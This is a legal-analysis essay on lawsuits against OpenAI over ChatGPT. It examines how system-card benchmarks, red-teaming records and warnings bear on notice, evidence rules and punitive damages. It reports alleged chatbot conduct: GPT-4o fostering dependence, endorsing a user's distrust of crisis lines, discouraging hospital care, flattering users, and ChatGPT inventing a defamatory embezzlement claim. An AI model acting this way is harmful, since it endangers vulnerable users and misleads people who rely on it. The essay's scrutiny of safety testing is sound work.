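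The complaint also misdescribes the metric. It calls the scores a "success rate for identifying" self-harm instructions, which suggests that OpenAI tested whether GPT-4o noticed that somebody was in danger. OpenAI's metric, "not_unsafe", is the share of answers that did not contain material the company's policy forbids, as graded by other AI models. A reply that changed the subject and offered no help could pass. The metric also counts a marginal breach and a serious one as the same failure, so a plaintiff would want to read the failed answers.

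There may be a smaller mismatch in what the two scores cover. In the agent card, OpenAI reported a single standard score for "self-harm/intent and self-harm/instructions". If OpenAI kept that grouping in the GPT-5 card, the 100% covers a wider category than the 73.5%.

OpenAI has also changed its description of the test in a way that both sides could use. In July 2025 it called the conversations "representative of production data". In its GPT-5.1 card that November, a few weeks after the Raines amended their complaint, it called them representative of "challenging examples" from production data and included its warning about average traffic. The Raines would quote the July wording because it makes 73.5% sound like ordinary performance. OpenAI would answer that in the July card it also described the set as deliberately harder and told readers to expect lower scores.

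### How much 73.5 percent can prove

The score depends on a sample, and its precision depends on how many conversations were in it. For a score *p* on *n* independent conversations, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* at 0.735, that gives:

| Conversations in the category | Margin of error | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| About 50 | 12 points | 61% to 86% |
| 200 | 6 points | 67% to 80% |
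| 500 | 4 points | 70% to 77% |

Even with the smallest sample, the score is too far below 100% for OpenAI to plausibly attribute the failures to chance. The number of conversations matters more when comparing models. If GPT-5 had scored 80% on the same 50 conversations, nobody could safely say which model was better without looking at the individual results.

The margin can't be applied to ordinary use, because OpenAI did not draw the conversations from it at random. Suppose that conversations as hard as these make up 1% of all those that touch on self-harm, and that GPT-4o fails 26.5% of them but only 0.1% of the rest. Its overall failure rate would be about 0.36%, or one conversation in 275. These proportions are invented, but they show why the test result would not support a lawyer who told a jury that ChatGPT "fails one suicidal user in four." The 100% figure doesn't measure ordinary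 use either, because it describes the model's answers to a set of prompts that had become too easy.

But Adam was not an average user. His parents' lawyers allege that by March 2025 he was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT, and that by April he was sending more than 300 messages a day. A test of difficult conversations may describe his situation better than an average would. The test may even be too easy, since a conversation counts as multi-turn after only a few exchanges and his went on for months. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) later announced evaluations closer to his case, which simulate extended conversations about mental health, and OpenAI reports using such tests for self-harm and emotional reliance in its GPT-5.4 Thinking card. A GPT-4o score on those tests would be more useful to the family than the 73.5%.

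The Raines would also need the score of the version of GPT-4o that Adam used. If OpenAI used the latest versions of its older models for comparison in August 2025, as it did in the GPT-5.4 card, the 73.5% is the score of a GPT-4o that it had changed since Adam last used it. One notorious update, on 25 April 2025, two weeks after he died, made the model so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

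Other evidence suggests that GPT-4o handled these conversations worse than its successor. In the August blog post, OpenAI said that GPT-5 had reduced poor responses in mental health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o. Outside experts later reviewed more than 1,800 answers and found 39% to 52% fewer problematic ones from GPT-5, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. These figures compare the two models and don't measure whether GPT-4o itself got worse as a conversation went on. The best public evidence for that claim is the blog post's account of degrading safeguards, which gives no figure.

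### Single prompts and the 2024 red-teaming

The allegation that OpenAI tested GPT-4o almost entirely with isolated prompts is hard to reconcile with the model's own card. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes work by more than 100 external red teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave, between early March and late June 2024. OpenAI ran the work in four phases:

| Phase | Red teamers | Type of conversation |
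|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Single-turn |
| 2 | 30 | Single-turn and multi-turn |
| 3 | 65 | Multi-turn |
| 4 | 65 | Multi-turn, in real time, through the voice feature of the iPhone app |

They covered self-harm, among other subjects, and OpenAI turned some of their findings into scored tests. It also used an internal set of conversations to check whether the model's refusals changed with the speaker's voice. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, published about six weeks before Adam died, also lists a test on toxic conversations from WildChat, a public collection of a million real ChatGPT conversations. So the GPT-5 card may show that OpenAI's standard scores came from single prompts, but it cannot show that the company never tried GPT-4o in conversation.

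The red-teaming record also has weaknesses. The card concentrates on risks from spoken conversation, which was new in GPT-4o, whereas Adam's exchanges were mostly typed messages and uploaded photographs. OpenAI wrote in a footnote that it found no text or image risks beyond those in its earlier GPT-4 cards. It released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, so about the last six weeks of red-teaming took place after the release. The card does not date the individual phases. Red-teaming also finds examples of failure without measuring how often they occur, so it could not have produced a figure to compare with the 100%.

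The Raines' lawyers, Edelson PC, also allege, citing press reports, that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. The red teamers had started about ten weeks before the launch, so the allegation is unlikely to be true of all the testing, but it may be right about the final review. The lawyers quote a later statement from OpenAI's preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, that the process was "squeezed".

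For OpenAI the red-teaming is an awkward defence, because it may help to prove notice. If red teamers held long conversations about self-harm in spring 2024 and watched the safeguards weaken, OpenAI had the information a year before Adam's death. If they saw nothing of the kind, the company looks more careful, but the family's expert will ask how long the conversations were. The answer is in the transcripts, which a plaintiff can request by phase and subject because the card describes them. (The same card has a passage on users' emotional reliance on the model, which raises a separate question about notice.)

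### What OpenAI knew before April 2025

The GPT-5 card proves that OpenAI had the 73.5% score by 7 August 2025, and the blog post proves that it knew of the weakness in long conversations by 26 August. Negligence depends on what the company knew or should have known by 11 April, and neither document gives a date that early. OpenAI wrote that it had "learned over time" that the safeguards could weaken, which suggests months rather than days, but the number of months is a guess. The lawyers plead in the alternative that OpenAI either found the problem in its testing before release or learned of it "in the ensuing months". Pleading this way is legitimate, and it acknowledges that the lawyers did not yet know which was true.

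They also stretch the post in places. According to paragraph 113(b), OpenAI acknowledged that multi-turn conversations are how people actually use ChatGPT. In the post, OpenAI wrote nearly the opposite, calling short exchanges "common" and contrasting them with long ones. According to paragraph 113(c), OpenAI admitted specific knowledge about GPT-4o, but the post's passage on long conversations refers to "our safeguards" in general, and GPT-5 was the default model by then. A jury could reasonably infer that the statement also covered GPT-4o, but OpenAI could call a witness to dispute that inference.

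The timing does not prove much about motive either. In paragraph 114, the lawyers say that OpenAI admitted the flaw "only after" they had shown how it probably tested GPT-4o. The post and the suit appeared on the same day. OpenAI wrote that it had planned to say more after its next major update but that "recent heartbreaking cases" had led it to publish sooner, so public attention evidently played some part. Earlier that month, OpenAI had written that GPT-4o sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency", and had introduced reminders to take breaks during long sessions. That earlier post doesn't mention safeguards failing as conversations grow longer, but it makes it hard to allege that OpenAI was completely silent before the lawsuit.

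OpenAI's moderation records may be better evidence of what the company knew than the benchmark it published in August 2025, because they concern Adam himself and predate his death in April. The lawyers allege that OpenAI's automated systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. OpenAI might reply that an automated flag is different from a person knowing something, and courts have rarely had to decide whether it is. Even if it is, the flags would still bear on what the company could have known.

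Concealment is the weakest part of the argument from the card. OpenAI published the 100% and the 73.5% in the same document, so it can hardly have used that document to hide the lower number. The Raines would have to show that OpenAI had a similar result before April 2025 and kept quiet about it, or that it published reassuring scores it knew to be misleading. They bring no separate fraud claim, so concealment would matter mainly to the unfair competition claim and to punitive damages, which California allows only on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Worse scores on a new test are at least as consistent with a company improving its tests and publishing the results as with a cover-up.

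### Is a new test a subsequent remedial measure?

Evidence rules often prevent an injured person from telling the jury that a company made its product safer after the accident, partly because a later repair is poor proof of earlier fault and partly because lawmakers do not want to discourage repairs. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars such evidence as proof of negligence, culpable conduct, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning. It allows the evidence for other purposes, such as impeaching a witness or proving that a safer design was feasible if the defendant disputes that.

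*Raine* is in a California court, where section 1151 of the Evidence Code applies instead. It excludes later "remedial or precautionary measures" only as proof of "negligence or culpable conduct". In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court held that this wording does not cover strict liability claims. The plaintiff blamed his crash on an aluminium gearbox housing, and the manufacturer had switched to malleable iron three years after the accident. The court let the jury hear about the change. It reasoned that a company making thousands of vehicles would not risk more injuries and lawsuits by leaving a defect in place just to keep an improvement from being used as evidence. In *Schelbauer v. Butler Manufacturing* (1984), the same court applied *Ault* to strict liability for failure to warn.

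The Raines can therefore use later changes to ChatGPT as evidence on their two strict liability claims, even if section 1151 bars that evidence on the negligence claims. One jury would probably hear both sets of claims. OpenAI could ask the judge to instruct jurors to consider the evidence only on the strict liability claims, but that instruction would be hard to follow.

It is less clear whether section 1151 covers the GPT-5 card's scores. The section applies to measures that, if taken earlier, would have made the event less likely. Parental controls fit, and so does sending sensitive conversations to a more careful model. OpenAI promised both soon after the suit, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*. The changes in OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), which help ChatGPT recognise risk that emerges over time, also fit.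 But running a test doesn't change what ChatGPT says, so an earlier test would have protected Adam only if OpenAI had acted on the result.

Federal courts have drawn a similar line. In *In re Aircrash in Bali* (1989), the federal appeals court that covers California treated a post-crash report as outside Rule 407, because the rule protects actual remedial measures, not the first steps towards finding out whether any are needed. That decision doesn't bind a California state judge on section 1151, but its reasoning applies easily there too. On that view, the 73.5% is an investigation result and the jury may see it on every claim. The blog post's sentence about degrading safeguards would be admissible for a similar reason, because it states what OpenAI had learned, but the post's promises of improvements would be more open to objection.

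OpenAI could reasonably respond that the test was part of the repair, because developers find failures, train the next model to avoid them and test again. It could add that developers will stop publishing unflattering comparisons if every one becomes a plaintiff's exhibit. *Ault* is only a partial answer to this. A manufacturer has strong reasons to fix a dangerous product regardless of the evidence rules, and probably to keep testing it, but much weaker reasons to publish an old model's bad score beside a new model's good one. But this argument is about publication, and section 1151 protects safety measures, so a judge would have to stretch the section to accept it.

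The dates could also mean that the rule does not cover the test. If OpenAI began building the Production Benchmarks before 11 April 2025, creating them was not "subsequent" to Adam's death. For anyone injured after 7 August 2025, the GPT-5 card predates the injury, so it is better proof that OpenAI had notice than it is for the Raines.

Later scores may also show that a safer design was feasible. In an October 2025 addendum to the GPT-5 card, OpenAI reported that the 15 August version of ChatGPT's default model scored 80.5% on self-harm instructions and the 3 October version 89%. The failure rate fell by more than two-fifths in seven weeks. If a witness for OpenAI testified that nobody could have made GPT-4o much safer, the family's lawyers would want to question the witness about those scores. OpenAI could reply that techniques available in October 2025 may not have existed when Adam was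 using ChatGPT. It could also point out that the August version, which it had presented as an improvement, still failed in about one in five hard conversations.

### OpenAI's answer

In its answer, filed on 25 November 2025, OpenAI argued that "a full reading" of the chat history shows that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death (IBTimes UK, *Adam Raine*). Its central factual claim was that ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times (MLex, *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine*, 2025). According to OpenAI, Adam told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people in his life. The company also relied on its terms of service, which prohibit use by under-18s and discussion of suicide or self-harm, and tell users that they rely on ChatGPT at their own risk (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*).

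OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats and that the company had given the court the transcripts under seal. The family later chose to keep only some of them sealed. Jay Edelson, the family's lead lawyer, replied that OpenAI had ignored the allegation that it rushed GPT-4o to market "without full testing".

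The figure of 100 referrals shows why the difference between the two tests matters. If somebody graded ChatGPT's replies to Adam one at a time, more than 100 would count as good answers, and the average might look excellent. The Raines argue that a few of the other replies did terrible harm, after ChatGPT had spent months winning their son's trust. Both accounts could be true of the same transcripts. The transcripts are also much better evidence of causation than any score, since they contain what GPT-4o told him. At most, the card can add evidence that the model tended to fail in conversations of this kind, and so that the harmful replies were not flukes.

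### The coordinated cases

On 14 November 2025, lawyers for other plaintiffs asked California's courts to put eight ChatGPT cases, including *Raine*, before one judge. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* reports that five of the eight concerned deaths and two concerned minors. The lawyers argued that the cases involved the same product "and even version". That argument supports combining the cases, but it could hurt the plaintiffs later if OpenAI shows that GPT-4o changed between injuries and that the 73.5% figure applies to only one version.

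OpenAI supported coordination, but the Raines opposed it. So did First County Bank, which is suing for the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request in the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February. The order covers twelve cases. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported thirteen, perhaps because the plaintiffs had listed another that Murphy declined to include for lack of proper notice. The proceeding is called *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, JCCP 5431. JCCP stands for Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding, California's procedure for managing related suits from different counties together.

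Murphy also stayed the cases until a coordination judge took over. During the stay, the parties could not file discovery motions or press challenges to the pleadings, but they still had to confer in good faith about outstanding discovery. The cases went to Judge Ethan Schulman. In the latest reported step, he approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs, made up of four co-lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), dated 4 August. Microsoft is now a defendant alongside OpenAI. There is no reported ruling in the coordinated proceeding on whether the complaints state valid claims or whether a jury may see the GPT-5 card.

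In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents several of the families, announced three more suits in San Francisco, one over the death of a 15-year-old. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI separately that week.

The Adams killing led to a second lawsuit, brought in federal court by the estate of her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg. OpenAI tried and failed to stop it, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Two courts may therefore have to decide what a jury can hear about the same deaths. *Ault* would let the bank use OpenAI's later safety changes to prove a design defect in the state case, but Rule 407 would bar that use in the federal case.

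## The GPT-4o system card: did naming a risk show knowledge or give a warning?

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 and published its system card on 8 August. Section 5.1, "Anthropomorphization and Emotional Reliance", discussed the possibility that users would treat the model as a person and come to depend on it. People who say that GPT-4o harmed them in 2025 now allege that much the same thing happened to them. Unlike the GPT-5 card in *Raine*, this card came before their injuries, so they don't have to infer what OpenAI knew from a later document. They still have to show that what OpenAI wrote amounts to knowledge of the danger that hurt them. OpenAI might argue that it had told the public about the risk.

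### What OpenAI wrote

The evidence in section 5.1 is thin. OpenAI reported that during early testing by red teamers and its own staff, some users spoke or wrote as if they were bonding with the model. It gave one example, "This is our last day together," and did not count such remarks or explain who made them. OpenAI said the remarks appeared benign, but it wanted to study the effects over longer periods and among more varied users.

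Most of the passage describes possible effects. A human-like voice might lead people to trust false statements. Users might form social relationships with the model and need other people less, which could help lonely people but harm healthy relationships. OpenAI added that a model's ability to complete tasks and remember details about its user creates "the potential for over-reliance and dependence".

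For several other risks in the card, OpenAI described a safeguard and a test result. For example, when it found that GPT-4o occasionally imitated the user's voice, it built a filter and reported how often the filter worked. For emotional reliance, it said only that it intended to "further study" the problem and, in the conclusion, that it hoped others would explore it too.

The study that followed was probably *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), which cites the card. OpenAI announced the research on 21 March 2025, seven and a half months after publishing the card. The researchers analysed more than three million conversations, surveyed over 4,000 users and ran a 28-day randomised trial with nearly 1,000 people. They found that very heavy use correlated with more signs of dependence, though people who were already lonely may simply have used ChatGPT more.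 The finding is still much stronger evidence of what OpenAI knew than one tester's remark.

### How the complaints use the card

Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal, died by suicide on 2 July 2025. Her mother, Kristie, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco on 11 June 2026. Her lawyers, who include Tech Justice Law, allege that Alice expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT about 41 times in eighteen months. They say GPT-4o sometimes gave her a crisis number but also endorsed her distrust of crisis lines and urged her to keep talking to it.

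Emotional dependency is central to *Carrier v. OpenAI*, yet the complaint never cites the GPT-4o card. The lawyers argue that OpenAI knew of the risk from its safety team's warnings, its moderation systems, its user data and industry research. They also quote Altman's remark that many people use ChatGPT "as a therapist, a life coach" and that "we haven't figured that out yet". OpenAI called the situation "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*.

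The card does appear in Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), a case about medical advice. Scott Winters, 54, was on leave from his church job because of dizzy spells. He alleges that GPT-4o diagnosed a nervous-system disorder, discouraged him from going to hospital and encouraged him to stay in his recliner for weeks. On 13 July 2025 he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, which his doctors attributed to lack of movement.

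In paragraph 77, his lawyers quote the card's conclusion, where OpenAI listed "risks related to anthropomorphism and emotional overreliance" and health applications among the subjects that deserved more research. They call this "awareness of the model's limitations". But the same list includes economic effects and the use of GPT-4o in science, and a list of research topics is weak evidence that a company knew its product would give dangerous advice. The lawyers also quote OpenAI as claiming that such models "can widen access to health-related information", but OpenAI wrote "can potentially widen access".

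They could have relied more on the card's health section. OpenAI reported there that GPT-4o beat its predecessor on 21 of 22 tests of clinical knowledge, but conceded that the tests did not measure how useful the model was in real medical work. That concession is much closer to what Winters says went wrong.

Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) shows how the card can complicate a plaintiff's case. Lines, who has bipolar disorder, survived a suicide attempt in late March 2025. He alleges that GPT-4o had spoken to him as Jesus before the attempt. In paragraph 145, his lawyers write that OpenAI "had never studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT" before the March 2025 research. The card shows that OpenAI had at least noticed signs of attachment by August 2024. A company can be criticized for never looking, but a plaintiff who wants punitive damages needs to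 show that it looked and carried on anyway.

The lawyers also try to prove knowledge with figures that OpenAI published in October 2025, seven months after the attempt. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The complaint converts this to about 800,000 people, although 0.07% of 800 million is 560,000. Both numbers are alarming, but an estimate published in October does not show what OpenAI knew in March.

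### From attachment to foreseeing a death

A plaintiff could easily use section 5.1 to prove that OpenAI knew of emotional reliance as a possible risk by 8 August 2024. It probably knew earlier, because red-teaming began in March and OpenAI dated the remarks to "early testing". The testers' notes should give the dates.

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* had already described this risk in 2021. Its section on how human-like systems can lead to over-reliance gives the invented example of a chatbot that tells an anxious user it is a qualified therapist. The paper classes the risk as "anticipated" and calls for more analysis of how likely it is. It also notes that people may respond socially to a chatbot even when they know it is not human. This last point matters in *Carrier* because the complaint concedes that Alice knew ChatGPT was not sentient.

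It is harder to link attachment to suicide or delusion, because somebody may grow fond of a chatbot without coming to harm. In the cases above, the plaintiffs allege that the user became attached, turned to GPT-4o in a crisis, and received replies that made the crisis worse. Section 5.1 is evidence about the attachment, and the multi-turn scores in *Raine* are evidence about the replies. The card offers even less evidence on delusion. Red teamers got GPT-4o to produce conspiracy theories, but they worried that these might be more persuasive when spoken aloud, not that the model would confirm a user's own delusions.

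How much this gap matters depends on the legal question. When a California judge decides whether a company owed a duty of care, *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery* (2011) treats foreseeability broadly: the judge asks whether the general kind of carelessness alleged is likely enough to cause the general kind of harm suffered. A passage about dependence, together with the earlier research, could help a plaintiff on that question. When the jury decides whether OpenAI was careless, it looks at the particular facts, including how serious the risk seemed at the time, so OpenAI would stress the word "benign".

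OpenAI could also cite older cases on suicide. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that church counsellors had no duty to refer a suicidal man to a professional. The families would answer that they accuse OpenAI of selling a product that encouraged suicide, which is worse than failing to make a referral. Under *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a careless defendant may be liable if it caused a mental illness that produced an uncontrollable impulse to suicide, but not if the person could still control the act. A system card cannot settle whether the product caused such an impulse, so the families would need the conversations and psychiatric evidence.

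The card's emphasis on speech is a weakness here, as it was in *Raine*. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, reads the card as acknowledging that a human-like voice could promote attachment. But the public version of GPT-4o produced only text at launch, and the harmful exchanges in these complaints appear to be mostly typed. OpenAI's sentence about memory is more useful to the plaintiffs because it also applies to typed conversations. The complaints date ChatGPT's memory feature to September 2024, a month after the card, and allege that OpenAI turned it on by default. OpenAI had begun testing the feature that February. A lawyer could therefore show that the company had connected remembering users' details with dependence shortly before it gave the feature to most of its users.

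Other sources provide some of the missing evidence. The 2026 review describes a 2022 study by Laestadius and colleagues of 582 posts about mental health from users of the chatbot Replika, which found patterns of emotional dependence. Because Replika was designed for companionship, OpenAI could question how far the results applied to a general assistant.

A company's knowledge of a risk is most specific when it concerns an individual user. In an April 2026 complaint hosted by Reason (2026), a woman alleges that OpenAI's safety systems deactivated the account of a man who was targeting her, that employees restored it, and that the company did nothing after she warned it about him. If she proves this, she will hardly need the system card's general passage on emotional reliance to show what OpenAI knew.

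### Google's research in *Garcia*

Megan Garcia made a similar argument about knowledge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of using Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. That October she sued the company that made the app, the company's two founders and Google, where the founders had previously built chatbots. Her lawyers cited Google's research on the dangers of human-like chatbots as proof that it knew of them. They also alleged that Google had declined to release the founders' earlier model because of safety concerns.

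In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of the claims proceed. She found it plausible that Google knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product, which was enough to support a claim that Google had aided the wrongdoing. As National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) explains, she also treated the app as a product because the allegations concerned specific design features. She allowed Character Technologies to assert its users' free-speech rights but was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. In July she refused to certify the decision for an early appeal.

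The court issued the order at the pleading stage, and the parties announced a settlement in January 2026, so no jury decided what Google's research proved. The order doesn't bind a California judge, and OpenAI describes ChatGPT in the coordinated cases as a "software-based service".

The GPT-4o system card applies more directly to its product than Google's research did to Character.AI, because it describes OpenAI's own model. But Garcia's lawyers could also point to Google's alleged decision to hold a model back, which suggests that somebody there took the danger seriously. OpenAI, by contrast, had already released GPT-4o when it published section 5.1.

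*Garcia* may be more useful to later plaintiffs as evidence of notice than as precedent. From October 2024, anyone running a chatbot company could read its detailed allegation that a teenager had become dependent on a chatbot and killed himself. A plaintiff can argue that this allegation should have prompted OpenAI to examine its own product more closely, without having to prove the allegation true. Winters, Lines and Alice Carrier all came to harm after October 2024.

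### Punitive damages

*Carrier* and *Winters* both include a claim for punitive damages, but section 5.1 falls well short of what such damages require. Section 3294 of California's Civil Code allows them for malice, which includes despicable conduct with a "willful and conscious disregard" of other people's safety. In *Taylor v. Superior Court* (1979), the California Supreme Court explained that the defendant must have been aware of the probable dangerous consequences and deliberately failed to avoid them. OpenAI wrote that effects "might" occur, without describing them as probable.

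The plaintiffs in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981) had stronger proof. Ford's crash tests had shown that the Pinto's fuel tank could rupture in a rear collision at moderate speed, and there was evidence that managers knew of inexpensive fixes and went ahead without them. The appeal court upheld punitive damages. To make a comparable case, the families would need evidence that internal tests showed GPT-4o encouraging suicidal users, and that OpenAI decided not to adopt a practical remedy.

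The plaintiffs would also have to connect that decision to someone senior. A company owes punitive damages only if an officer, director or managing agent (someone with real authority over company policy) took part in the misconduct, authorised it or ratified it. A researcher who wrote part of a system card probably would not qualify. The complaints address this by alleging that Altman personally overruled the safety team to bring the launch forward. If the plaintiffs can prove that, it will matter far more to their claim for punitive damages than the system card.

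If a plaintiff shows the jury section 5.1, OpenAI will want the jury to read all of it. The words "appear benign" and the promise of further study suggest that OpenAI had considered the risk and thought it modest. The promise helps OpenAI less if senior staff received the study's results in early 2025 and did little about them. The *Lines* complaint, citing a *New York Times* report, alleges that OpenAI waited several months before acting on the research.

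### Could the passage count as a warning?

OpenAI could argue that the system card disclosed the risk of emotional reliance to anyone who read it. That might help against a charge of concealment, but it is a weak defense against a claim for failure to warn. A warning has to reach the people at risk, in language they understand, and convey how serious the danger is. People can use ChatGPT without opening the system card. Section 5.1, which covers the risk, begins about twenty pages into the PDF, after test results on hacking and biological weapons, and uses terms such as "externalities" and "omni models".

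Even a user who found the passage would have learned little about how to stay safe. In it, OpenAI did not mention suicide or psychosis, identify who was most vulnerable, or advise anyone to limit their use or seek help. It suggested that a relationship with the model might benefit lonely people. A customer building an app on GPT-4o might have learned something useful, and suppliers can sometimes rely on a knowledgeable business customer to pass on a warning. But OpenAI provided ChatGPT directly to Alice Carrier, with no business customer in between.

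The warning users did see was a short label that, according to Winters's lawyers, read "ChatGPT-4o can make mistakes. Check important info." This gives OpenAI some defence in *Winters*, where the complaint is largely about bad medical information. It would help much less in *Carrier*, because the label concerns accuracy and a user can become dependent on a chatbot even when it is accurate.

OpenAI has a better argument that the risk was still too uncertain to require a warning. In *Finn v. G.D. Searle* (1984), a drug case, the California Supreme Court worried that a duty to warn of every tentative report would overwhelm doctors with warnings. One remark from a tester looks tentative. But the argument weakens with time, because by July 2025 OpenAI had its own large study and the public allegations in *Garcia*. OpenAI would also have difficulty arguing that the danger was too obvious to need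 a warning, because it had told researchers that the danger needed more study.

The plaintiffs would still have to prove that a proper warning would have made a difference. That will be difficult for Winters, because his own complaint says he told GPT-4o that people in his church thought he was "crazy for not going to the hospital", and his wife is a registered nurse. OpenAI will ask why a written warning would have persuaded him when they had not. His lawyers argue that GPT-4o had led him to discount other people's advice, so he needed the warning before he came to trust the chatbot. Alice Carrier's family faces a related problem, because she already knew that ChatGPT was a machine and a reminder would not have added anything. Their lawyers would have to show that a warning about dependence, perhaps one that her friends and relatives also saw, would have changed what she or they did.

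### Does this punish the developer that looked?

One objection is that if courts treat section 5.1 as a confession, they penalise OpenAI for looking into emotional attachment and reward a competitor that never tested for it and so has no such passage to explain.

The law of notice resolves much of this because it also covers what a company should have known. Courts generally hold manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court applied that standard to asbestos makers, along with a duty to test their products. Strict liability for failure to warn also covers risks that were knowable from the best available scientific knowledge. A competitor that said nothing about the risk would therefore still be held to knowledge of the same 2021 paper and Replika study. Knowledge alone also does not make a company liable. A developer that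 found signs of dependence, investigated promptly and changed its product could use that record to show that it had taken care.

The objection is stronger for punitive damages, because conscious disregard requires actual awareness. A company that never looked for the risk has some protection against them unless the plaintiff can prove it avoided looking on purpose, which is hard without written records.

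## Walters v. OpenAI: documentation as a defence and as a standard of care

Plaintiffs in the suicide cases use OpenAI's documents against it, but a developer can also use its record of testing and warnings to show that it took care. OpenAI did so successfully, without citing a system card, in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia defamation case it won in May 2025.

### The invented lawsuit

On 3 May 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edits the gun-rights website AmmoLand, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. The Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group on whose board he sat, had just sued the attorney general of Washington State. Riehl pasted in parts of the complaint, and ChatGPT summarised them correctly. He then started a new conversation and supplied only a web link. ChatGPT replied that it had no access to the internet. When Riehl entered the link again, ChatGPT described a lawsuit that did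 not exist. It soon named Mark Walters, a syndicated radio host, as the defendant and said he had embezzled money as the foundation's treasurer, a post he had never held.

Riehl was a friend of Walters and knew that much of this was wrong. He confirmed within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false and never published it. Walters sued OpenAI a month later. Judge Tracie Cason declined to dismiss the case in January 2024, so it went through discovery. OpenAI then asked for summary judgment.

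In its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), OpenAI relied heavily on its warnings. It warned users under the text box that "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts", and told them in its terms of use to check the output. Riehl conceded that he had seen ChatGPT produce "flat-out fictional" answers before.

Cason ruled for OpenAI on three independent grounds, as Tedone (2026) recounts in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*. She found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. She also found that Walters had not proved fault, whether the test was negligence or "actual malice", the knowing or reckless falsehood that a public figure has to prove. Finally, he had no damages to recover, because he had testified that he was not claiming any harm.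 OpenAI would therefore have won even if Cason had said nothing about negligence, and her ruling does not bind other courts.

### What the judge accepted as proof of care

In a Georgia defamation case, negligence means falling short of what a reasonable publisher in the defendant's position would do, with the skill and experience typical of the profession. Walters offered no testimony, documents or expert report on the point, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. He argued instead that releasing ChatGPT was careless because OpenAI knew it would invent facts. Cason answered that such a rule would make OpenAI liable for every error "no matter the care it took", which is strict liability under another name. (Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, quotes this part of the order at length.)

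OpenAI's expert, Christopher Jules White, wrote that all the major language models sometimes "hallucinate", or make things up, and that nobody can predict every such error. OpenAI had tried to reduce these errors by training on a great deal of data and then by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers steer further training. White considered it technically infeasible to check each answer for accuracy before the user saw it. Walters did not rebut any of this. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), Cason found that White's testimony showed OpenAI "leads the AI industry" in trying to avoid such mistakes. She also counted the warnings in the company's favour.

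The passages of White's report that OpenAI quoted contain no error rate. They describe effort ("great lengths") and make a comparison ("industry-leading"), so an opposing expert could have asked how often this model invented accusations, how often its rivals did, and whether OpenAI had measured either. Because there was no opposing expert, Cason had nothing to weigh against White's account.

Walters tried to use the warnings as an admission of fault. In his *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), he called ChatGPT the "high-tech equivalent of the neighborhood gossip" and quoted Sam Altman's remark that he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth". OpenAI had admitted in its formal answer that Altman was quoted as saying this, but that judicial admission covered only the fact that he was quoted. Neither the remark nor the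 warnings could establish what a careful company would have done about the errors.

### The card that reached the court

OpenAI's brief cited thirty exhibits, including the blog post that launched ChatGPT, the terms of use and screenshots of the warnings, but no system card or technical report. White may have consulted such documents, but OpenAI quoted nothing from him that mentions one. Riehl had been using GPT-3.5 Turbo, for which OpenAI seems never to have published a system card. Even if it had, the hearsay rule would have made a live expert more useful to OpenAI than its own published claims.

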